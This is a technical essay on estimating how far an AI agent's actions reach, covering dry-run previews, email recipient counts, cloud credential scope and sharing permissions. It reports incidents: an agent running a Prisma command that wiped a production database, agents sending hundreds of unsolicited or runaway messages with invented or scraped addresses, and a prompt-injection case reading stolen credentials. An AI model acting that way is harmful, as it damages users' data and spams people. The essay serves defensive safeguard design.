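EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, has a `DryRun` flag that tests only permission:

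```
aws ec2 terminate-instances --instance-ids i-0123456789abcdef0 --dry-run
```

In a dry run, if the caller has permission to delete the machine, EC2 returns the error code `DryRunOperation` and a message that the request would have succeeded. Otherwise, it returns `UnauthorizedOperation`. The reply is the same for an idle test machine and a company's main server. It doesn't list the disks that EC2 will delete along with the machine, but a `describe-instances` query returns a `DeleteOnTermination` setting for each disk.

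| Preview | What really runs | What it never simulates |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Queries for current settings, and the rules for when a change forces a replacement | Provisioner scripts, and effects on resources outside the state file |
| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Permission checks, validation, merging and admission controllers | Starting or stopping containers, and garbage collection |
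| CloudFormation change set | A comparison of templates, and checks for three causes of failure | Custom code that the template calls during an update |
| Azure what-if | Template expansion, a comparison with live resources, and by default permission checks | Deployment scripts inside the template |
| EC2 `DryRun` | A permission check | Any effect at all |

### Preview flags in git and rsync

Many command-line tools have a flag that lists changes without making them. For example, `git clean -fd` deletes files and folders that Git is not tracking, and `git clean -nd` lists them instead. Git prints a single line for a folder that contains only untracked files, so one line could represent 10,000 files. `git push --dry-run` shows which branches a push would update, but it doesn't send the update, so it can't show whether the server would reject it.

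`rsync` copies files between folders or machines. With `--delete`, it also removes files at the destination that the source lacks. Adding `-n` turns the command into a preview:

```
rsync -avn --delete build/ server:/srv/site/
```

If `build/` is empty because an earlier step failed, the output will list every file on the website as a deletion. The preview must otherwise use the same flags as the real command. Without `--delete`, it would list no deletions, even if the real command would remove the whole site.

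### A comparison that reset a production database

A preview command can itself be destructive. Prisma is a toolkit that JavaScript and TypeScript developers use to define and change a database's structure. It saves each change as a migration, a file of SQL commands. The command `prisma migrate diff` compares two versions of the structure and prints the differences. If one version exists only as a folder of migrations, Prisma has to run them to determine the resulting structure. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that it does this in a second, temporary database. Prisma empties this shadow database before running the migrations.

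In July 2026 a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had run this comparison on a personal project and given the live database's address as the shadow database. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of the developer's account, *Incident 1676* (2026), Prisma dropped all 22 tables, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the migrations folder was out of date and lacked two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, so Prisma did not recreate them when it rebuilt the structure.

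Another developer, azarapersi, made the same mistake with a database hosted at Railway. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* describes how azarapersi passed the production address in the `--shadow-database-url` option while comparing the migrations folder with the project's schema file, and Prisma deleted every table.

A checker that classifies commands by name would probably treat Prisma's `diff` as read-only. It could predict the damage only if its specification recorded that the command deletes everything in the database passed to `--shadow-database-url`. The checker could then query that database and block the command if it found any rows, because a scratch database should not contain data worth keeping.

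Prisma's documentation warns against using the same address for the main and shadow databases. A program can compare the two addresses, but a database often has several, so two different addresses can still lead to the same database. Permissions are more reliable. If the address had contained a read-only login, the reset would have failed.

Antipov's article relays advice to use dry runs and review changes before running a command. That advice would not have been enough here, because the agent was already running a comparison. An estimator needs to work out the reach of a preview command before it runs, as it would for any other command.

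In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Madden (2026) writes that version 8 compares structures offline and has no shadow database. This would remove the cause of both losses. The article promotes the new version and gives no test results, but the change is in the design, so it does not depend on an agent heeding a warning.

### Keeping a preview valid until execution

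A preview is useful only if the system later makes the same change. In Terraform, this means applying the saved plan file:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

When the agent runs `terraform apply` with a saved plan file, Terraform makes only the changes in that file. It doesn't prompt for confirmation, so someone has to review the plan before the command runs. If the agent runs `terraform apply` without naming the file, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the one someone approved.

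HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, also discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms it, according to the company's *Run modes and options*. This check doesn't detect changes to the data inside a resource. If a plan deletes an empty database and customers start using that database before anyone applies the plan, the state file stays the same and the plan still looks valid. A tool can reduce this risk by letting plans expire after a few minutes and repeating any row counts just before applying a plan.

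CloudFormation can execute a specific change set, and it then deletes the stack's other change sets because they no longer match the updated stack. Azure's what-if doesn't save a plan to apply, so the deployment works out its changes again. In Kubernetes, a caller can include the object's `resourceVersion`, which changes with every update, and the server will reject the request if the object has been modified since the preview. When overwriting a Git branch, a caller can use `--force-with-lease` to specify the commit they expect to find there, and the push fails if the branch has moved.

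Madden describes a comparable check in Prisma 8. Each database stores a marker for its structure's version, and a migration will not run if the marker does not match the version the migration starts from. This would catch a migration aimed at a database with a different structure, but because the marker records only structure, it would miss new data in a column that was empty when someone approved its removal.

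Approval also has to apply to one exact plan. An agent that can write to the folder could replace `tfplan` after the review, perhaps just by running the plan command again. To prevent this, a tool can record a cryptographic hash of the reviewed file and apply the plan only if the file's hash still matches. The agent must not hold credentials that would let it make the changes another way. After losing his database, Grigorev chose a simpler arrangement in which he reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

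## How many people a message will reach

A single email address can belong to one person or to a mailing list of everyone in a company. Mail systems have no full equivalent of a Terraform plan, so an estimator has to work out who will receive the message, or at least how many people will, before it is sent.

### Expanding the recipient list

A mail server delivers to a group by replacing it with its members, and the same replacement determines who gains access when someone shares a file with the group. An estimator can do this in advance:

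1. Put every address from the To, Cc and Bcc fields in a queue.
2. Take an address from the queue. If it belongs to a person, add that person's main address to the set of recipients. A set holds each address once, so this removes duplicates.
3. If it belongs to a group, add the group's members to the queue, unless the estimator has already expanded that group. This covers nested groups, and it prevents an endless loop when two groups contain each other.
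4. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.
5. Compare each address's domain with the organisation's own domains to separate internal from external recipients.

Suppose an agent writes to three lists with 400, 250 and 100 members, and 60 people are on both of the first two. The message reaches 400 + 250 + 100 − 60 = 690 people. If 20 of them reply to all, each reply goes to roughly 690 people, which adds about 13,800 deliveries. The replies don't reach anyone new, so a useful estimate gives both the number of people and the number of deliveries.

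Some calls don't list recipients. In Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, a `replyAll` request can consist of just an earlier message's identifier and the new text. As with PocketOS's volume identifier, the estimator has to look up the identifier, in this case to find the earlier message's recipients.

### Recipients that an estimator cannot list

A dynamic distribution group has a query, such as "everyone whose office is in Leeds", instead of a fixed list of members. The estimator needs the query's current result. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, the command `Get-DynamicDistributionGroupMember` returns the group's members, but Exchange Online recalculates the membership only about once a day.

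An administrator can also hide a group's membership from outsiders, or the agent's account may lack permission to read it. When an app lacks the permissions it needs, Graph sometimes returns an error and sometimes returns only limited information, according to *Group.Read.All*, a reference page on one such permission. An error at least reveals that information is missing, as it does in Kubernetes.

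Senders normally can't see recipients' forwarding rules. A rule may copy every message to an assistant or a private account, and that mailbox may have a forwarding rule of its own. Forwarding between two mail systems can also create a loop. Microsoft describes one between Exchange and a Unix machine in which every new message keeps circulating. A program that sends one message every 15 minutes would leave 96 messages circulating after a day.

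An address at another organisation could belong to one person or to a list with 50,000 subscribers, and the sender's directory doesn't show which. Exchange's warning about external recipients doesn't help, because Exchange does not evaluate it for groups in remote domains. In these cases the estimator should report a minimum and state what is unknown, for example "at least 690 people, plus one outside address that may be a list".

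### Getting a count from the mail system

MailTips are notices that Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, shows while someone is writing a message. One warns that a group has more members than a set threshold. The default is 25, and Microsoft (2025) kept that figure when it announced the warning for Outlook's mobile apps. An agent that sends mail through Graph bypasses Outlook and its warnings, but it can request the same information:

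```
POST https://graph.microsoft.com/v1.0/me/getMailTips
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "EmailAddresses": ["all-staff@example.com"],
  "MailTipsOptions": "totalMemberCount, externalMemberCount"
}
```

The reply gives the group's total number of members and the number outside the organisation. Microsoft also lists options for checking whether a moderator has to approve messages to the group and whether a recipient has an automatic reply switched on. The call needs only permission to read mail, according to Microsoft, so it may return a count even when the agent can't list the group's members.

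Counts alone don't show how much the lists overlap. For the three lists above, MailTips would return 400, 250 and 100, and the estimator could only narrow the message's reach to between 400 people (if the largest list contains the other two) and 750 (if nobody is on more than one). The upper figure is safer to show a reviewer, and in this example it is less than 9% too high.

The counts can also be out of date. Microsoft's *MailTips in Exchange Online* explains that Exchange reads the number from stored data, called group metrics, instead of counting the members each time. A background process refreshes that data periodically, so Office 365 for IT Pros' *MailTips* (2020) advises against expecting complete accuracy. If a list gained 5,000 members this morning, Exchange may still show yesterday's count.

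Sometimes no recipient count is available. Practical 365 gives three reasons this can happen with a company's own Exchange servers: the metrics may not exist yet for a new group, Exchange doesn't count external members by default, and in the writer's test lab it never produced metrics for some complex dynamic groups. A program that treats a missing count as zero would let through messages to the groups whose size is hardest to predict.

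The split between internal and external recipients can be wrong too. Exchange compares each recipient's domain with a list of domains the organisation has registered as its own. Microsoft reports cases where colleagues appeared as external because their mail was on a system missing from that list. This error overstates external reach, which is less dangerous than understating it.

Google's Directory API returns the members themselves, so an estimator can remove duplicates. By default it lists only direct members, so a nested group of 300 people appears as one entry. Adding `includeDerivedMembership=true` includes the members of nested groups. The results come in pages of at most 200, so a program that reads only the first page finds at most 200 people. A group can also contain an entry of type `CUSTOMER`, which represents every user in the organisation.

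In Slack, a workplace chat service, calling `conversations.info` with `include_num_members=true` returns the number of people in a channel. All of them can read a message posted there, but how many are notified depends on its text. `@channel` notifies every member, and `@here` notifies only those who are active. Adding `@channel` to a message in a 5,000-person channel can therefore raise the number of notifications from almost none to 5,000.

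Bulk mailing tools define their recipients with a saved filter called a segment. Mailchimp's API returns a `member_count` for each segment, which works like the row count for a SQL filter and may be out of date by the time a scheduled campaign is sent. If a request to create a campaign leaves out the segment, the campaign goes to the whole mailing list, just as a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause removes every row in a table.

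### Reply-all storms

If a fixed share p of a list's N members reply to everyone, the replies produce about p × N × N deliveries. Doubling the list therefore quadruples the number of deliveries.

The best-known early case took place at Microsoft on 14 October 1997, the date that Bliss (2013), who worked there at the time, gives. An employee noticed that they were on an unfamiliar list called Bedlam DL3 and wrote to the list asking to leave it. Other members replied to all with "Me too!", and more replied to all asking people to stop. Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), by the engineer Larry Osterman, estimates the traffic. It assumes that 1,000 of the list's 13,000 members replied and that 200 of those had requested receipts:

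- Replies: 1,000 × 13,000 = 13,000,000
- Receipts: 200 × 13,000 = 2,600,000
- Total: 15,600,000 messages in about an hour

The total is only an illustration, because the number of people who replied is a guess. The post also gives the list's size as 25,000 in one place, which would raise the total to 30 million. A fault in the software that passed mail between servers created duplicates. The software crashed after delivering a message to 8,000 people, restarted, and delivered it to the same 8,000 again. No estimate based on the list's membership would have predicted those copies. Recovery took about two days.

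In 2006 someone at Microsoft started another email storm by trying to recall a message they had sent to a list of 2,500 people with the list itself as the sender. Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) explains that each recipient's copy of Outlook reported to the sender whether the recall had worked. The sender was the list, so each report went to all 2,500 people. If every copy sent a report, the recall produced 2,500 × 2,500 = 6.25 million deliveries, which an estimator would have missed if it treated a recall as a harmless correction.

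England's National Health Service (NHS) had a far larger email storm on 14 November 2016. An IT consultant in Croydon wrote to a dynamic list that she believed had fewer than 20 members, but a software configuration error sent the message to every NHSmail account in England, about 840,000. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) cites the official report's count of 500 million emails in 75 minutes, compared with three to five million on a normal day. Silicon UK quoted a same-day Twitter estimate of 186 million, but that was the product of rough figures for emails per person and number of staff.

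Dividing 500 million by 840,000 gives about 595 messages to the whole list. One reply each from fewer than one in 1,400 recipients would have caused that much traffic. The official report did not blame the consultant or the people who replied, because none of them could see how large the list was. The mail system's contract required a limit on how much mail a user could send at once, but the supplier, Accenture, had not built it.

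### Limits on recipients and replies

After Bedlam, Microsoft added a limit on the number of recipients per message. Such a limit restricts how many people a message reaches only if it counts the people inside each group. Microsoft's old support note *Limiting the Number of Recipients of a Message* describes a setting that counts the entries in a user's personal list but lets a sender with the right permissions exceed the limit by using a list stored on the server. Exchange Online still counts a group in the company's directory as one recipient, so a message to one group of 50,000 people is within the limit.

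Exchange Online also has a feature that detects reply-all storms and blocks further replies. Microsoft first set fixed thresholds for all customers, then let administrators change them (Microsoft, 2021). The table lists the original rule, the later defaults from Kernel Data Recovery, and the ranges from an advance notice that Petri reproduced.

| Setting | Original rule | Later default | Permitted range |
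|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum recipients | More than 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Replies to all within 60 minutes | 10 | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Length of the block | 4 hours | 6 hours | 1 to 12 hours |

Kernel Data Recovery gives 24 hours as the longest block, so Microsoft may have extended the range after the notice. With the default settings, ten replies on a list the size of the NHS's would produce 8.4 million deliveries before the block began. No setting would protect the 690 people in the earlier example, because the lowest permitted minimum is more than 690 recipients. The feature also doesn't block the first message, which is the one an agent is most likely to send by mistake.

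KnowBe4's *Microsoft Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* describes a cap on how many external recipients an organisation can email in 24 hours. Microsoft began enforcing the cap in April 2025 and calculates it from the number of licences. The cap limits an agent's external reach by email, but all of the organisation's other mail also counts towards it.

### Mass messages from agents

The agents in the cases from 2025 and 2026 did not choose an oversized list. They sent many separate messages.

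In early 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to iMessage. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of other contacts. Counting distinct recipients would have made the 500 messages look minor, because they went to only two people. A limit on messages per person would have stopped them early.

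The other cases come from AI Village, where the non-profit Sage gives a group of language-model agents their own computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. In autumn 2025, Claude agents there tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) reports that the agents invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An estimate based on the number of addresses would have been several times too high. An estimator could check internal addresses against the directory, but often the only evidence that an outside address doesn't exist is the error message that comes back after sending.

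In the week of 22 December 2025, agents with the goal of performing random acts of kindness sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports 24 emails from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11 from Claude Opus 4.5 on the first day, and a running total of 157 "acts" by Christmas Day. A language model wrote this day-by-day account, which carries a warning about possible errors and counts emails and acts instead of people. The number of people reached is therefore uncertain, but was probably in the hundreds at most.

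Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed one of these emails from the project's published logs. Opus 4.5 found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, by adding `.patch` to the web address of a GitHub code change, which reveals the author's email. It then typed and sent the message in Gmail's web page over several sessions. The final action was a button click, so a checker that read only that action would have found no recipient.

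Even with the address, a checker would have predicted that each email would reach one person. To detect a campaign, it has to keep a list of everyone the agent has contacted during a task and compare the number of people on it with a limit before each new message. It can also search the mailbox for earlier messages from the recipient. That would enforce the rule AI Village adopted on 26 December, which forbids unsolicited emails to anyone who hasn't contacted the agents first.

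The project introduced the rule through instructions to the agents. Willison at first thought that disabling their email accounts would be better, then noted that an agent with a web browser could register for a free account elsewhere. A counter on the original mailbox would miss every message sent from the new account.

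## What a credential can reach

An agent that deletes one file per call can still empty a storage system over many calls. How much it can affect in total depends on its credential, the password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity. A credential's reach is everything its holder could affect through any series of calls, so it is an upper bound on the effects of each call made with that credential and of all those calls together.

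*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of operation–resource pairs that the agent can carry out at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. One such pair is the operation "delete files" and the resource `reports`, a bucket (a container for files) in S3, AWS's storage service.

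Permissions limit only direct effects. A full bound must also include the downstream effects of everything the credential can change, such as cascades into tables it has no permission to access.

### The order in which AWS checks policies

AWS controls access through policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. It denies every request by default, except those from an account's root user. AWS (2025) describes the checks it then applies. In the table, a role is an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily.

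| Step | What AWS checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every applicable policy, for an explicit deny | A single match ends the process with a refusal |
| 2 | The organisation's resource control policies, which cover the resources in its accounts | AWS refuses the request unless they allow it |
| 3 | The organisation's service control policies, which cover the users and roles in its accounts | AWS refuses the request unless they allow it |
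| 4 | The resource's own policy, such as a bucket policy | An allow here can be enough to grant access |
| 5 | Identity policies, which belong to the user or role | AWS refuses the request if neither these nor the resource's policy allow it |
| 6 | The permissions boundary, a ceiling on what identity policies can grant | AWS refuses the request if a boundary exists and does not allow it |
| 7 | The session policy, an optional limit that a caller sets when obtaining temporary credentials | AWS refuses the request if one exists and does not allow it |

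For a role whose account also contains the resource, the usual result is:

effective permissions = (identity ∪ resource) ∩ organisation ∩ boundary ∩ session − explicit denies

Each term is the set of actions that one kind of policy allows. The formula omits the term for a boundary or session policy that does not exist.

### From 40 buckets to 22

Suppose an agent uses a role whose identity policy allows it to delete files in 40 buckets.

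| Policy or permission | Effect | Buckets within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | Allows deletion in 40 buckets | 40 |
| Organisation policy | Denies deletion in 25 of them | 15 |
| Permissions boundary | Covers only 10 of the remaining 15 | 10 |
| Permission to assume another role | Adds 12 other buckets | 22 |

An estimator that reads only the identity policy reports 40, which is too high. One that applies every limit on the agent's role but ignores the other role reports 10, less than half the real figure. The boundary must allow the agent to switch roles, but it does not apply to requests the agent makes after switching, so the 12 extra buckets could include the five that the boundary removed.

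Some resource policies also bypass a boundary. If a bucket policy grants access directly to the agent's current session, rather than to its role, AWS allows the request even if the boundary doesn't cover it. If three of the five excluded buckets had such a policy, the role alone could delete from 13 buckets instead of 10. An explicit deny would still block the request.

AWS has a simulator that tests a role's permissions without performing the action:

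```
aws iam simulate-principal-policy \
  --policy-source-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent \
  --action-names s3:DeleteObject \
  --resource-arns arn:aws:s3:::reports/2026/q3.csv
```

An estimator could repeat this for a file in each bucket, and then for the other role. However, the simulator can't include bucket policies when it tests a role, so it would miss the three extra buckets. It also tests only the actions and resources that the caller lists.

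### Why permissions are hard to list

Policies often use wildcards instead of naming each action and resource. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) reports that the single entry `s3:*` grants 106 actions. The study covered 789 open-source applications that run on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. In 354 of them, at least one policy used `*` for the resource. That wildcard covers every resource in the account that the action can apply to, including any created later, so a list of buckets can be out of date as soon as someone adds one.

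The list of actions can change too. Many customers use ready-made policies that AWS maintains. Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe how, in December 2021, AWS accidentally added permission to read S3 files to its support service's policy, which was supposed to allow access only to information about the files.

A credential's reach can also depend on conditions in the policy. A policy might allow deletion only from the office network or only before a certain date, so the same credential can have a different reach depending on when and where it is used. Listing every possible request is impractical because an IPv4 address alone has about 4.3 billion possible values. Even counting the permitted addresses is difficult. Zelkova, AWS's policy analysis tool, treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than a threshold number of addresses. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024) report in *Projective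 model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* that this check is difficult to write in a form that all of Zelkova's solvers support.

Small differences in wording can also reverse a condition's effect. In an example from Zelkova's developers, a policy lets anyone send messages to a queue if the request comes from a source called `mytopic`. Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` to the condition makes it true whenever a request has no source, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out. A program that searched only for the name `mytopic` would classify both versions as restricted.

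### How Zelkova turns policies into formulas

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how Zelkova analyses all possible requests without listing them. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a formula about strings, numbers and other values can be true, then searches for a request that makes the formula true.

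Their example has two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read every file in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. With p for the person and r for the file, the formulas for reading are:

```
X:  (p = student   AND r = exam)
 OR (p = assistant AND (r = exam OR r = answers))

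Y:  r is in the course folder
AND NOT (p = student AND r = answers)
```

To check whether Y allows anything that X does not, the solver looks for values that make `Y AND NOT X` true. It finds some, because a stranger can read the answers under Y but not under X. If no such values existed, the solver would have proved that Y was no more permissive than X.

A similar query can test an agent's credential against a limit. Suppose the agent should delete files only from buckets whose names begin with `scratch-`:

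```
p = agent-role AND a = s3:DeleteObject
AND the policies allow (p, a, r)
AND NOT (r is in a bucket whose name begins with "scratch-")
```

If no values satisfy this formula, the limit holds for every bucket, including any created later under the same policies. The estimator therefore gets an upper bound without listing the buckets.

Wildcards make this problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly selected questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time, and a safety check should then assume the access is allowed. In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It later handled a billion solver queries a day, but one call can start several solvers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

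Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, and its answers can't always be combined correctly. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a bucket of photos in one account and a role called Ace in another. The bucket's policy allows access for Ace's account but does not name Ace, and Ace's identity policy allows access to the bucket. Checking the bucket's policy alone finds no permission for Ace, but AWS allows the request because the account can pass its access on to its own roles. An estimator that required each policy to name Ace would miss a bucket that Ace can read.

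Their tool models this delegation and then uses Zelkova to evaluate the individual policies. Its results matched those of AWS's real authorisation code in all of roughly 1,500 test cases covering different combinations of policies. The tests also revealed two cases that AWS's documentation did not describe correctly. The researchers all work at AWS and the code is private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. With a median response time of 182 milliseconds, the tool is fast enough to run before an agent's call, but it is an internal AWS service.

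### What the cloud providers' tools can answer

Customers can get some of these answers from IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes reports on access from outside an organisation, access from inside it, and unused access. AWS added the internal report in June 2025 and updates it daily. It combines identity, resource and organisation policies to show which users and roles can reach chosen S3 buckets, DynamoDB tables or RDS database snapshots.

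These reports list the identities that can reach a given resource. An estimator needs a list of the resources that the agent's role can reach, so it has to collect the findings for every monitored resource and keep those that mention the role. The list will omit any resource that nobody chose to monitor. For access from another organisation's account, IAM Access Analyzer has no information about which users or roles exist there, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*.

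Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer can start from the identity:

```
gcloud asset analyze-iam-policy --organization=ORG_ID \
  --identity="serviceAccount:agent@PROJECT.iam.gserviceaccount.com" \
  --expand-resources --analyze-service-account-impersonation
```

The last option also includes access that the agent can get by acting as another service account, which is an identity for a program. This kind of check would find the 12 extra buckets in the worked example.

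In Azure, the closest equivalent is a list of an identity's roles and the level at which it holds each one. A role held at the level of a subscription (a billing and management unit) applies to everything in that subscription, so the estimator has to list the resources each role covers.

| Tool | Why its answer can be too high | Why its answer can be too low |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Access Analyzer, internal findings | Someone may have removed access since the last daily update | It covers only chosen resources of certain types |
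| Google Policy Analyzer | It ignores deny policies | It ignores the separate access lists that some storage buckets use |
| Azure role assignment list | It leaves out deny assignments | It does not show what someone can do with a storage account's keys |

The keys in the last row are a common reason for underestimates. Anyone with permission to retrieve a storage account's keys can use them to read and delete its files, even without a role that explicitly grants access to those files, unless an administrator has turned the keys off.

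### Identities that can act as other identities

The other role in the bucket example may be able to switch to further roles. An estimator can represent these connections as a graph in which each node is an identity and an arrow from u to v means that u can act as v. The agent's reach is everything that its own identity, or any identity reachable from it by following arrows, can do. The estimator can find these identities with the same search it uses on a dependency graph.

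An arrow can represent permission to assume a role directly, to start a machine that runs under another identity, or to issue new credentials for another identity. PMapper, an open-source tool from the security company NCC Group, builds such a graph for the users and roles in AWS accounts. It can show, for example, which identities can delete a given bucket's files, either directly or by acting as another identity. BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, does similar work for Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra ID, which many organisations use to manage staff accounts.

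Such arrows may be fairly common. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 21.4% of the applications they studied had permissions that could let them obtain wider access. They classified permissions by keyword and did not test whether each one could be used this way, so the share of applications with a usable route could be lower.

Like any dependency graph, this one may include connections that a condition blocks, and it leaves out connections to systems it does not cover. For example, an agent with write access to a code repository might be able to edit a script that runs with a cloud role, but a graph of the cloud account would contain only the role and not the repository. An identity that can edit its own policies is a harder case, because its current permissions are no longer an upper bound on what it can reach.

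### OAuth scopes and tokens that cover everything

Agents often reach email, documents and code through OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user without knowing the user's password. The app receives a token with one or more scopes, which are labels for types of access. With that token, the app can usually do only what both the scope and the user's permissions allow, so the reach of the same scope can vary widely between users.

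GitHub's `repo` scope, which its older "classic" personal access tokens also use, covers every repository that the user can access. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with such a token and has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. The scope would look the same for a student with three repositories and an administrator with 3,000, so the estimator has to query GitHub to find out which repositories the user can access.

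Microsoft Graph's `Mail.Send` permission comes in two forms. The delegated form lets an app send mail as the user who signed in. The application form lets it send mail as anyone in the organisation, unless an administrator restricts it. An estimator that records only the permission's name can't determine whether the app can send from one mailbox or 10,000. Neither form limits who can receive the messages, so the credential gives almost no useful bound on how many people an agent could email.

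Some services offer narrower tokens. Google Drive's `drive` scope covers all of a user's files, while `drive.file` covers only files that the app created or the user opened with it. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can cover a single repository. An OAuth extension published in 2023 lets an app request access to particular items, but only if the provider supports it.

### Credentials an agent can find

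All these calculations start from the credential someone gave the agent, but the agent may find others, as in the PocketOS case. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding agent runs with its developer's privileges, and malicious text leads it to read a file of cloud credentials on the developer's machine.

If the agent in the bucket example runs on a laptop that also holds a developer's key with delete rights on 60 buckets, including the original 22, the agent can reach all 60. The policies for the agent's role would not show this.

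A better estimate needs an inventory:

1. List every credential that the agent's process can read or use, including those in environment variables and files and any that a cloud machine supplies to its programs.
2. Work out what each one can reach, including through other identities.
3. Add any further credentials found there, such as passwords in a store that the agent can now open.
4. Repeat until the list stops growing.

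Secret scanners can help find credentials in files, but they mostly recognise them by format and may miss an ordinary password in a text file. The inventory is shorter and more reliable if the agent runs under its own account in a container that holds no credentials except those its task needs.

### Permissions granted and permissions needed

Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions granted to their 789 applications with those that the code appeared to need. With wildcards expanded, developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, and the code needed 1,896. Of the applications, 47.7% had more permissions than they needed, and the median application had 9 and needed 1. The mean was about 682 granted permissions per application, so a minority of very broad policies must account for most of the total.

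In one example, five functions of a task-management program shared a policy with six database permissions, though each function needed only one. As a result, the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

The study inferred these needs from source code, without records of the applications in use, and its analysis could miss calls that a program constructs as it runs. The sample came from public projects, so private company systems may differ. The count also covers only types of action, not how many resources each one applies to. Permission to delete files counts once, whether it applies to one bucket or every bucket in the account.

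Older figures also show excess permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 academic study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated tasks attached to code repositories) had more permissions than they needed. They also cite Microsoft's 2023 finding that identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft sold a product for removing excess permissions at the time, so that figure deserves more caution.

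There is less evidence about agents. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, and found over-privileged actions in thousands of them. The excess privileges came mainly from the written instructions, so a scan of the code alone would miss much of it. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Kaiyue Yang and others that gave 11 agents a choice of tools in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Neither study compares the permissions that deployed agents hold with a log of those they use.

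An organisation on AWS can use Access Analyzer's report on unused access to compare the permissions its agents have with the ones they use. An agent may still need a permission it has not used, such as one for restoring a backup after a failure.

Developers can trim an ordinary application's permissions once because it does the same work every day, but an agent's needs change with each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task, because the task arrives as text. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is, but withholding one credential doesn't stop the agent from using others on the same machine.

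GitHub already supports part of this approach. A GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can issue tokens that expire after one hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. A token for summarising issues could be limited to reading one repository. If the next task is to fix a failing build, the agent will need to write code there, and a person or a program has to decide whether to issue a token that allows this.

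## Sharing and permission changes: who gains access to what

An agent can also change what other people's credentials allow, for example by sharing a folder or adding someone to a group. The reach of such a change is its set of new access pairs. Each pair combines a person with an object that the system lets them use after the change but did not let them use before. If A is the set of all permitted pairs for one type of access, such as reading, then:

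new pairs = A after the change − A before the change

Suppose an agent shares a folder of 300 files with a group of 120 people, 20 of whom could already read every file.

- Pairs that the call covers: 300 × 120 = 36,000
- Pairs that already existed: 300 × 20 = 6,000
- New pairs: 36,000 − 6,000 = 30,000

The call contains only one folder, one group and a role such as "reader". If the role were "editor" and the 20 people could previously only read, the call would create 30,000 new person-file pairs for reading and 36,000 for editing, so each type of access needs its own count. A reviewer should also see the number of people and the number of files, because 30,000 pairs could also mean that one person gained access to 30,000 files. Subtracting the pairs that exist after the call from those that existed before it shows who loses access, which matters when an agent tightens permissions.

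### Inheritance and group membership

In Google Drive, people who can open a folder can generally open everything inside it. Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access* describes one exception, the limited-access folder, which only people added to it directly can open. If 40 of the 300 files were in such a subfolder, sharing the parent folder would create 260 × 100 = 26,000 new pairs. The group would see the subfolder's name but could not open it. The estimator can find these folders by reading each item's `inheritedPermissionsDisabled` field.

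Users could also restrict single files inside a shared folder until 22 September 2025, when Google ended this option (*Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025). According to the University of Michigan, Google has since applied limited access automatically to some older items, including individual files. Google's developer guide still describes limited access as unavailable for files, so an estimator that followed the guide and checked only folders would wrongly count some files as accessible to the group.

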